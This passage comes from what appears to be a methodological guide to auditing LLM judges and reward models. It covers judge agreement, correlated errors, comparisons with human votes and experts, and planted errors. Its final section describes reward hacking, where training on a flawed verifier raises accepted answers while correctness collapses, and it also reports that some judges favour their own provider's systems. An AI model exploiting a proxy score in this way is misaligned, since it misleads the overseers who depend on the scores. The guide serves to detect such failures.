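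The judges disagreed on 2,393 answers, and in 2,175 of these cases GPT-4.1 accepted an answer that Haiku had rejected. Replacing Haiku with GPT-4.1 therefore raised the acceptance rate for judged answers by about 6 percentage points. The increase was 4.9 points for Claude models, 4.2 for GPT models and 6.9 for the other 13 models. Zhan and colleagues argue that Haiku probably hadn't favoured Claude models, because if it had, they would have gained the least. This is only weak evidence, because Claude models did gain less than the 13 others. The smaller gains for Claude and GPT models more likely reflect their already high scores, which left fewer rejections to reverse.

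A ranking can also look stable because much of the score doesn't come from a judge. In *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model receives information about four people and a question about someone it must recognise from a face, a voice or a description. In 391 of the 750 questions, that person is one of the four, and a judge grades the answer. In the other 359, the person isn't among them and the model should decline to answer. A program checks this by searching for phrases such as "cannot determine".

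Oh and colleagues replaced the original judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with two others and compared the rankings of 11 models.

| Replacement judge | Rank correlation with the original, all questions | Rank correlation with the original, judged questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.91 | 0.66 |

They conclude that the overall ranking is reasonably robust to the choice of judge. That is true, but partly because nearly half of the questions kept their old scores. The last column is the better guide to which model answers best when the person is present, and it is much less reassuring. Its value of 0.63 is also imprecise, because with 11 models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.90. Those models were an earlier set than the one in the benchmark's main results, so the check supports the judging method more than the published ranking.

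### High agreement and different pass rates

Two judges can agree on nearly every item and still disagree about whether a result clears a bar. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 75 tasks from real research projects. A judge grades every item on each task's checklist, so it isn't a mixed benchmark. Lin and colleagues compared two judges on the same 9,874 items from a subset of the tasks.

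| | Qwen3.8-Flash passes | Qwen3.8-Flash fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passes | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fails | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agreed on 92.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.72. But DeepSeek passed 82.1% of the items and Qwen passed 88.0%, because in 648 of their 715 disagreements Qwen passed an item that DeepSeek failed. The two judges' rankings of seven agents still had a correlation of 0.96. Lin and colleagues had no human labels for these items, so the table doesn't show which judge was right.

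A gap of this size would change the release decision in the running example, but not the ranking. Suppose the developer switched to a judge that gave both systems a pass rate six percentage points lower on the 400 judged tasks. Each system would lose 24 passes. A would drop from 760 to 736, below the release bar of 750, but would still beat B by 50.

Disagreement between judges can grow when a task requires every item to pass. Tasks in *ARE-bench* have about 16 items on average, and DeepSeek failed 7.5% of the items that Qwen passed. If those failures were independent, a 16-item task that passed under Qwen would have only about a 29% chance of passing under DeepSeek. Rankings based on fully passed tasks were also somewhat less stable across judges, with an average correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for rankings that gave partial credit.

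### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

None of these re-runs compared the judges with people, but Han and Kim did, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They took 4,000 comparisons from 2025, covering nine systems in 33 pairings, and left out votes for a tie. Five judges then compared the same pairs of answers in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim counted the result as a tie.

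They preregistered four hypotheses, which means that they fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the judgments that would test them.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges often disagree with individual votes (median kappa below 0.6) but rank systems much as voters do (median rank correlation above 0.8) | Kappa 0.22, rank correlation 0.67 | No |
| Conclusions shared by two providers' judges match the voters more often than one judge's conclusions | 90% against 80% | Yes |
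| A judge needs at most twice as many verdicts as human votes to reach a stable conclusion | True of four judges | For four of five |
| Three judges all disagree with a vote more often than they would if their disagreements were independent | 15.8% against 3.5% | Yes |

The first hypothesis failed because the rankings varied so much from judge to judge. Han and Kim compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a correlation of 0.67 means that six pairs are reversed.

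| Judge | Kappa with votes | Rank correlation with voters | Pairs reversed (of 36) | Pairings with no stable match to voters (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

The kappas are low partly because the judges' results included 12% to 22% ties and the votes included none, so every tie counted as a disagreement. The rank correlations don't have this problem, but the benchmarks above use Spearman correlations, which would be higher for the same rankings. The five judges' Spearman correlations range from 0.22 to 0.97.

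The last column covers the 23 pairings in which voters favoured one system by a reasonable margin. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached the voters' conclusion in 22 of them. In eight pairings, it took 50 or more human votes to reach that conclusion reliably. The other judges failed to match the voters reliably in 6 to 16 pairings, even with up to 100 verdicts, because collecting more verdicts from the same judge reduces noise but doesn't correct a consistent difference between its preferences and the voters'.

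Such differences were common. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems more than voters did, while Haiku favoured its own company's systems less. Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, and the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. The judges could still be right about quality, since voters may reward style over correctness. These differences are errors if the verdict is about what users prefer, but if it is about correctness, the votes are also a proxy.

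### What a second provider added and cost

Han and Kim tested the second hypothesis with the three cheapest judges, one from each provider. They used 23 pairings in which voters had a statistically significant preference and checked whether each judge, or two judges together, reached the same conclusion.

| Judge or judges | Pairings with a conclusion (of 23) | Conclusions that match the voters |
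|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, requiring two judges to agree raised the share of correct conclusions by 10 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 19). All the gain came from catching Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help, because both were wrong about the same pairing.

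Someone who began with Haiku and checked against Luna would have discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the only wrong one. Without human votes, they couldn't have known this, because the judges' answers don't show which judge is the poor one. Han and Kim therefore recommend using a second judge to detect an unreliable judge, not to replace human labels.

They departed from the registered plan. The plan had six judges, and they dropped the sixth, an open-weight model, after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. They say the reason was logistical, since it required another hosting account. At the same stage they changed how a majority vote of the judges treats ties and missing verdicts, which doesn't affect the hypotheses. They also never ran one of the planned baseline methods.

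Dropping the sixth judge can't have caused the first hypothesis to fail. Even if that judge had ranked the systems exactly as the voters did, the median correlation would have been 0.78, still below 0.8. The second result is more fragile because it depends on Luna, one of only three judges. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor results may come from that setting rather than from the model. The 10 points is therefore not a reliable estimate of the typical benefit of a second judge.

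The method itself is cheap. Han and Kim spent about $157 on judging, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip a re-run.

### Why a surviving verdict is weak evidence

If the verdict changes when a reasonable judge replaces the original one, the choice of judge decided it. If the verdict stays the same, the evaluator has learned less, because both judges may have made the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each reach the right verdict on which of two systems is better 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a verdict they share is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, that figure drops to 87%.

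The 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. For each judge, Kohli recorded which items it got wrong, and then calculated the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of two judges. With $k$ judges, the effective number of independent votes is

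$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). If the judges' errors were independent, the correlation would be 0 and the effective number would be nine. At this correlation, a second judge raises the effective number from 1 to only 1.44, and adding more similar judges could never raise it above about 2.6.

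The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Most of these models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, and people disagreed on many of the items. The correlation could be quite different for current judges on clearer tasks. But Kohli found similar effective numbers, between 2.0 and 2.5, on two other sets of language items and on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

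Unanimous judges can look much worse when compared with individual users' votes. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the team that runs Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the user had voted for it only 60.6% of the time.

A good reply to this is that a single vote is noisy. A user may vote carelessly or have unusual tastes, and then every good judge will disagree with that vote. The same objection applies to the fourth hypothesis. Suppose users vote against the answer most people would prefer 25% of the time, and three judges each miss that answer 15% of the time, independently. All three judges would then disagree with the vote about 16% of the time, almost exactly what Han and Kim observed, even though the judges share no bias. In their study, averaging many votes for each pairing also left only one mistake that all three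 judges shared, so Han and Kim don't treat the fourth result as proof of shared errors.

Noisy votes can't explain Kohli's results as easily, because each gold label comes from 100 people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) addresses this noise by measuring how well individual people agree with each other. Five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers in Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

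| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer meets checkable task requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

If judges and people were measuring the same quality with independent noise, a judge and a person should agree about as well as two judges or two people do. The correlation in the first two rows should then be about 0.36, but it is only 0.21 and 0.24, which is 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people. Noise in individual ratings doesn't explain this gap, so the judges share a standard that differs from the one people share. On the checkable requirements, agreement between a judge and a person is 88% of the agreement between two people. These were mostly older judges working in languages that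 models may handle less well, so the gaps may be smaller elsewhere. But they suggest that agreement between judges is better evidence about checkable criteria than about matters of taste, where several judges can reach the same verdict and still differ from what people would decide.

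## Comparing the judge with verified answers and human graders

Judges can make the same mistake, so an evaluator needs gold labels from another source to measure how often a judge is wrong. The evaluator can have the judge grade outputs that a verified check has already scored, or have experts grade a sample of the outputs that only the judge scored. The first method costs less, but the judge's accuracy may not carry over to tasks that no program can check. The second tests the judge on the tasks that matter, but experts often disagree.

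### Grading outputs that already have answers

In the running example, verified checks scored 600 tasks and a judge scored 400. The evaluator can run the same judge, with the same prompt, on both systems' outputs for the 600 verified tasks, which takes 1,200 extra judge calls. The evaluator shouldn't give the judge the reference answers or test results, because it had none for the 400 tasks it scored. Comparing the judge's decisions with the verified results gives one two-by-two table for A and another for B. If the judge accepts many more of A's wrong outputs than of B's, its error depends on the system.

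These error rates apply to the judged tasks only if the judge is about equally accurate on both kinds of task. That is doubtful if the verified tasks are calculations, which the judge can redo, and the judged ones are letters to customers, which have no answer to work out.

Norman and colleagues show that a judge's accuracy on one benchmark can transfer poorly to another. They ran the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the gold label is the answer a person preferred, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items where the gold label is the objectively correct answer. Four of the judges scored as follows.

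| Judge | Matches the correct answer (JudgeBench) | Matches the preferred answer (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 84.1% |

The four judges are within a point of each other on MT-Bench but 30 points apart on JudgeBench, where guessing would score about 50%. Testing Llama only on preferences would not have shown that it often picks the wrong answer. Gemini's score on correct answers would have overestimated how often it picks what people prefer, although noise in the preferences probably explains part of the difference.

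The 21 judges' kappa rankings on the two benchmarks have a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Llama drops from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Some of this movement is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. They turned off built-in reasoning for seven of the judges, which might do better with it on.

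An open-ended task often has a part that a program can check, such as which files an agent opened. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a program that compares an agent's log with a list of the evidence it needed and the evidence it was allowed to use. In one case, two judges scored a plausible response at 0.85 or higher, but the program scored it 0.000 because the agent had never retrieved the file its answer depended on.

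Failing the program's check doesn't prove the answer was false, because the program also tests how the agent reached it. For example, an agent might correctly say that nobody wrote a report on an outage, even though it never searched the folder where such reports belong. A judge's high score would be wrong as a verdict on whether the agent checks before answering, but it could be right as a verdict on the answer alone. Flynt suggests that such failures are common, though a single response can't show how common. The approach is still useful because it gives gold labels on the judged tasks themselves, at least for what the log records.

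A judge's error rate also depends on what it can inspect. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges could tell whether agents had succeeded in 516 attempts at 155 tasks. Judges that could search the web or inspect the resulting files and databases had an average F1 score of 0.72, 0.13 higher than judges working from text alone. (F1 combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.) Scripts and people supplied most of the gold labels, but a vote among six language models supplied them for some search tasks, so on those tasks the test partly compared judges with other judges. An error rate measured without tools does not apply to the same judge used with tools, or vice versa.

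### Planting errors

When nearly all of a system's outputs are good, an evaluator may not have enough bad ones to test whether the judge rejects them. One solution is to add an error to an output that didn't already contain it. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does this with AI research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. A language model inserted one error into each agent's record or report, and two people confirmed that the error was present in the altered copy and absent from the original. This produced 472 pairs. A judge passed a pair only if it gave the original a higher score than the copy.

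| Where the error was | Pairs | Best judge | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These figures are lower than a coin flip would give, but they count ties as misses, so the comparison is misleading. Qwen3-32B passed none of the reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it usually gave both versions the same score. Ties still matter in practice, because a judge that gives a faulty report the same score as a sound one isn't penalising the fault.

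However, the errors were deliberately small, and a judge scoring a long report on a short scale might reasonably leave the score unchanged. A test for a pass-or-fail verdict should use errors serious enough that experts would fail the output. It should also include unaltered outputs, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. Planted errors may still be easier or harder to spot than errors that systems make on their own.

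### Blind grading by experts

For many tasks, such as judging advice or research plans, people are the only source of gold labels. Comparing judges with people became common after 2023, when the study that introduced MT-Bench found that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time in general chat, as DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. That result is now only of historical interest, because it came from old models and a different kind of task than most current evaluations use.

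The evaluator follows the same procedure as in the blind audit of verified checks described earlier, sampling outputs from every system and every score range. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, the evaluator might sample low, middle and high scores separately, with extra outputs near the pass mark, where a small error can change the result.

Sampling this way changes the mix of outputs, so the evaluator has to weight the results before calculating sensitivity and specificity. In the running example, the judge passed 340 of A's outputs and failed 60. Suppose experts review 50 from each group.

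| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Experts accept | 45 | 10 |
| Experts reject | 5 | 40 |
| Good outputs among all 400 (estimate) | 306 | 12 |
| Bad outputs among all 400 (estimate) | 34 | 48 |

The estimates for all 400 outputs give a sensitivity of 306/318, or 96%, and a specificity of 48/82, or 59%. Calculating the rates directly from the reviewed outputs would wrongly give 45/55, or 82%, and 40/45, or 89%, because the sample contains far too many failures. The specificity estimate is also very uncertain. It falls from roughly 80% to 40% as the share of bad outputs among the passes rises from about 4% to 21%, the limits of its 95% interval. The evaluator would need to repeat the exercise for B before using the rates to correct either score.

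Expert labels can reveal a judge that is barely better than guessing. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's result is at the edge of what luck could produce. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

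The rerun suggests that we can't assume newer models are better at this task. It doesn't show that models are getting worse, because a below-chance score on so few pairs may also be luck. And since people reach only about 77%, a judge that matched the labels on every pair would agree with these particular experts more often than other experts do.

To account for this limit, DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other. They have not yet applied this rule to their own judges, which grade an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The rule is weak in small studies, which can detect only large differences. If two experts agree on 80% of 40 outputs and the judge agrees with an expert on 70%, the difference could easily be chance, so the rule would keep the judge.

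It is safer to decide in advance how much worse than an expert the judge may be, and to keep the judge only if the data rule out a larger gap. Ruling out a gap of more than five percentage points would take roughly 500 outputs if both agreement rates were really 80% and the two estimates were independent. Few evaluations have that many expert labels, so most can rule out only larger gaps.

### When experts disagree

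Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and treat that label as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a judge look better than people when it isn't. The paper reanalyses three sets of ratings on software work. One set covers 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4 on how well it explained the reason for the change.

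On half of the messages, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points. He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but handles several raters and numerical scales. On these contested messages, the people agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.40, and GPT-4 agreed with their median at 0.63. GPT-4 therefore seemed better than a person at finding the consensus.

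That comparison is unfair because the median of six ratings is less noisy than any one person's rating. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other five. Agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

Selecting contested items also favours the judge. If an evaluator picks the items on which people disagreed, those people's measured agreement will be low, partly because the selection captures their careless ratings. The judge's measured agreement isn't lowered in the same way, because its ratings played no part in the selection. On contested summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 in both programming languages tested. When He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to decide which summaries were contested, the person led by 0.48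 in one language and 0.39 in the other. Because a person gains a similar lead under the same kind of selection, such a lead isn't evidence that a judge is better than people.

Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the fairer human baseline on every criterion, although the gap on code readability could be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better, but they used prompts written for older models. Human disagreement doesn't explain all of their shortfall. Even on summaries where all three people gave the same score for content, the newer models' agreement with that score was 0.52 to 0.68.

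An evaluator should have at least two experts grade part of the sample, report how well the experts agree, and give the judge's results separately for the outputs they agreed on and the outputs they didn't. Removing the disputed outputs would make the judge look more reliable than it is on the full set.

### A split that the judges did not reproduce

The average of several experts' grades can also hide two incompatible standards. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. They all had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's essay.

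On ten answers to two of the questions, the examiners agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. On the five answers to the third question, their alpha was −0.34, which is worse than chance. The disagreement came from three of those answers, which reached the correct conclusion but cited only a general rule and left out the exception that decided the case. The regulation gives a correct answer 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good, but it doesn't specify how to treat this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1 or 2 points out of ten, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

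Of the 26 judges, 22 gave the three answers average scores in or near the range that the two lenient examiners used. Three judges averaged between the lenient and strict ranges, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner. No judge consistently scored within the strict range.

A candidate needs roughly half marks to pass a session of the real exam, so the choice between these readings could decide a close result. But if an evaluator compared judges with the examiners' average, the lenient judges would score better, and the evaluator would probably choose one of them. The strict standard would then drop out of the evaluation without anyone deciding to reject it. Adding more judges wouldn't help, since almost all of them are lenient in the same way.

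It is unclear how far this result extends. Classifying the judges by three essays is unreliable, and a two-to-one majority of examiners is weak evidence of what most Thai examiners think. The lenient reading may also be the better one. An evaluator who finds such a split should calculate the verdict under each reading. If the verdicts differ, the people responsible for the standard need to choose between the readings, because measuring the judge's accuracy cannot settle that choice.

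### Unclear criteria, contested standards and mistakes

A judge and an expert can disagree over a rubric for any of three reasons. Suppose a judge grades letters to customers who have complained.

| Source of disagreement | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear criterion | "The letter apologises", when the letter reads "we regret any inconvenience" | Experts interpret the words differently, and agree once somebody clarifies them | Rewrite the criterion and grade again |
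| Contested standard | "The tone is right for a complaint" | Experts understand each other but want different things | Choose a standard openly, or report the verdict under each |
| Judge's mistake | "The letter states the refund amount", when it gives none | Experts agree, and the judge's decision contradicts the letter | Count it as a judge error |

Only the last cause is clearly an error by the judge, so counting all three as errors would exaggerate its error rate. Dismissing every disagreement as subjective would hide real mistakes.

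When the judge and an expert disagree about an output, the evaluator can give it to a second expert who doesn't know about the dispute. If the second expert agrees with the first, the judge is probably mistaken. If the experts disagree, each can write down what the criterion requires, which shows whether they read it differently or apply different standards. The evaluator should also give the second expert some outputs on which the judge and first expert agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

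The Thai examiners' dispute combines the first two causes. The regulation is incomplete, but someone has to decide how serious the omission is before anyone can improve the wording. If an evaluator had asked a language model to clarify the regulation, the model would probably have chosen the lenient reading, as most of the judges did.

Han and Kim (2026) tested this kind of repair in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They used five judges from three companies and three sets of outputs with existing human labels: news summaries, medical conversations and casual chats. They split each rubric into smaller criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. They gave Claude examples that had divided the judges, and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, Claude also rewrote an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the rest of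 the rubric.

| | Change in agreement among judges (alpha, 95% interval) | Change in agreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Casual chats | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

(Each set uses a different measure of agreement with people, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable with each other.)

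On news summaries, the judges agreed more with each other after the rewriting, but not detectably more with experts. Rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among judges by 0.074 more than rewriting the random ones. The apparent decline on medical conversations and the small gain among judges on casual chats were not significant after Han and Kim corrected for making nine comparisons. A small benefit is still possible, but on summaries the rewriting probably doesn't raise agreement with experts by more than about 0.02.

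A plausible explanation is that Claude resolved each ambiguity in a way that made sense to the judges but may not have been what the experts meant. In all three sets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed criteria than after rewriting the random ones, though each difference could be due to chance. Disagreement among judges is still an easy way to find criteria that need attention. The people who own the standard should then rewrite those criteria, and the evaluator should check the new version against new human labels.

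### Two benchmarks where judges and experts agreed

Other studies from 2026 found much closer agreement. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents can investigate a computer after a break-in and plan the repairs. Three judges scored the agents' reports on 280 checkpoints, such as whether a report identified a scheduled task that the attacker had left behind. A security expert then graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's grades and the judges' average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.94, which penalises large differences more than small ones, and differed by 0.15 points on average.

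Wang and colleagues also report that the scores were within one point of each other on 98% of checkpoints, but one point is a wide margin on scales that run only from 0 to 2 or 3. Averaging three judges probably increased agreement too, since any two of them gave identical scores on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints. Only one expert graded the checkpoints, so we can't tell whether another expert would have graded them the same way.

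*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested answers to open-ended questions about Chinese law. Three legal experts and a judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, graded six models' answers to 50 questions. The experts and the judge model ranked 90% of model pairs in the same order, but their agreement on individual criteria was only moderate, at 79% (kappa 0.59).

Both results can be true because a model's score adds up many criteria, an average of 19 per question across the benchmark, so mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. The scores of several of the six models were also far apart.

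Some of the disagreements may be the experts' own mistakes. They earned about $1.50 per question, and each question required about 114 decisions (19 criteria for each of six answers), so they may have worked quickly. The whole comparison cost about $221, while writing and checking the benchmark's reference answers and rubrics cost about $154,000, so the evaluators could have afforded a larger or more careful comparison.

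Several differences could explain why these judges did better than the ones in Han and Kim's study. The most obvious is that both benchmarks check answers for specific content. A criterion in *LEXRUBRIC* must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and make sense on its own. One example is whether the answer states that a repairer's claim on a car takes priority over earlier security interests. A judge can look for that statement without having to decide how good the answer is. This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that judges agreed with people most on checkable requirements.

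A yes-or-no format isn't enough by itself, though. The medical conversations in Han and Kim's study also had yes-or-no criteria, from physicians, yet the judges agreed poorly even with each other, at an alpha of about 0.38. Those criteria came from 34 categories that apply across many conversations, whereas the legal experts wrote new criteria specific to each question, which left less to interpret.

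People had also set more of the grading standard in advance. The legal experts first agreed on how answers should handle common situations, such as missing facts or an emergency. Several of them then independently drafted criteria for each question and combined the drafts. For *SecRespond*, Wang's team carried out the break-ins, so they knew what the attacker had left on each computer. A judge had to check a report for a known fact, which is closer to matching a reference answer than to giving an opinion.

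The choice of questions may also have made the legal judge look better. Chen and colleagues started with 872 questions and kept 649, after repairing or removing ones whose rubrics failed to separate stronger models from weaker ones. This probably removed some ambiguous criteria, so the 79% may be too high for a rubric that hasn't been screened the same way. None of these studies varied one factor at a time, so they can't show how much each factor contributed.

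Specific criteria also move some of the judgment from grading to writing the rubric. In both studies, the experts and the judges used the same rubric, so their agreement shows that the judges applied it much as an expert would, but not that a high score means good legal advice or a safe repair plan. An answer could meet every criterion and still contain a serious mistake that nobody anticipated. To test for this, an evaluator can ask experts who haven't seen the rubric whether they would accept each answer, and compare their decisions with the rubric scores.

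## Auditing reward models and scores used in training

An error rate measured against gold labels describes how accurately a judge scored one set of outputs. It may stop applying once a developer trains a system on the judge's scores, because training changes what the system produces.

Suppose the developer of system A trains it further on similar tasks, using the judge's decisions as the reward. The new version passes 380 of the 400 judged tasks, up from 340. In the expert review described earlier, the judge accepted about 96% of A's good outputs and 41% of its bad ones. At those rates, 380 passes would imply about 391 good outputs, up from 318. But the judge would also pass 380 if A still produced 318 good outputs and training had replaced 40 bad outputs that the judge rejects with 40 bad ones that it accepts. The judge's specificity would then have dropped from 59% to 10% without any change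 to the judge.

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including wrong ones that the scorer accepts. As a result, the proxy score can rise while true performance falls, which researchers call reward hacking. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to cheat.

### How acceptance can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. In the kind of training they study, a program accepts or rejects each answer, and accepted answers become more likely. Let $p$ be the share of answers the program accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the program never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

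$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers displace right ones among the accepted answers. The right side is the correctness gained because the program accepts more answers overall.

Correct answers and wrongly accepted ones earn the same reward. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyse, whichever starts out more common increases relative to the other. In their simulations, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

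They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. A correct answer has twelve correct digits, but the program that set the reward checked only the last two. The table shows average results on new problems over five training runs. The last row follows from the first two.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 69.5% | 99.4% |
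| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 56.2% | 97.8% |
| Program's specificity | 44% | under 1% |

Moya and colleagues designed this task to produce the problem. They first taught the model to give some wrong answers that the program would accept, so these outnumbered correct answers before the reward training began. The result shows that near-total collapse is possible, but not how often it happens in practice.

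They also prove, more generally, that training logs alone can't reveal wrongly accepted answers. The training procedure responds only to what the program accepts, so a run in which every accepted answer is right produces the same log as an otherwise identical run in which some are wrong. Collecting more scores from the same program doesn't help. Somebody has to check at least some answers another way, or know something else about the task that rules out one of the two possibilities.

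### Plotting the proxy against a gold score

The basic audit is to save several versions of the model during training, have each one answer the same held-out tasks, and score the answers with both the proxy and an independent gold standard. If the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has started to fall, the later versions are probably worse than the earlier ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed reward model stood in for human graders. The score from this reward model, called the gold score, rose and then fell as training moved the trained model further from its starting point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar divergence with medical questions, as did *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) with models that compare answers and *Better Call Reward* (2026) with legal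 questions.

| Study | Training steps | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | 240 to 600 | about 60% to 72% | 31.2% to about 28% |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | 320 to 460 | 1808 to 1972 | 803 to 502 |
| *Better Call Reward* | 15 to 45 | −0.350 to −0.088 | 50.0% to 33.3% |

In the second row, the two ratings use different scales, so only their directions are comparable. The gold rating also came from a reference scorer, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* doesn't conclude that people would have found the answers worse. In the third row, the gold score covers only 84 questions, and the proxy score comes from training batches instead of those questions. But a larger comparison from the same study is convincing, because across 320 held-out questions, training turned 141 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right.

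The direction of the two curves matters more than the distance between them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same amount to every output's true score still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. The gold score can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so the audit needs several saved versions, not just the first and last.

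An evaluator can make the same plot with the number of candidate answers on the horizontal axis. Many coding evaluations count a problem as solved if any of several answers passes. Suppose a system never solves a certain problem, but a judge wrongly accepts 2% of its answers. With one answer, the problem has a 2% chance of counting as solved. With 128 independent answers, the chance is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%.

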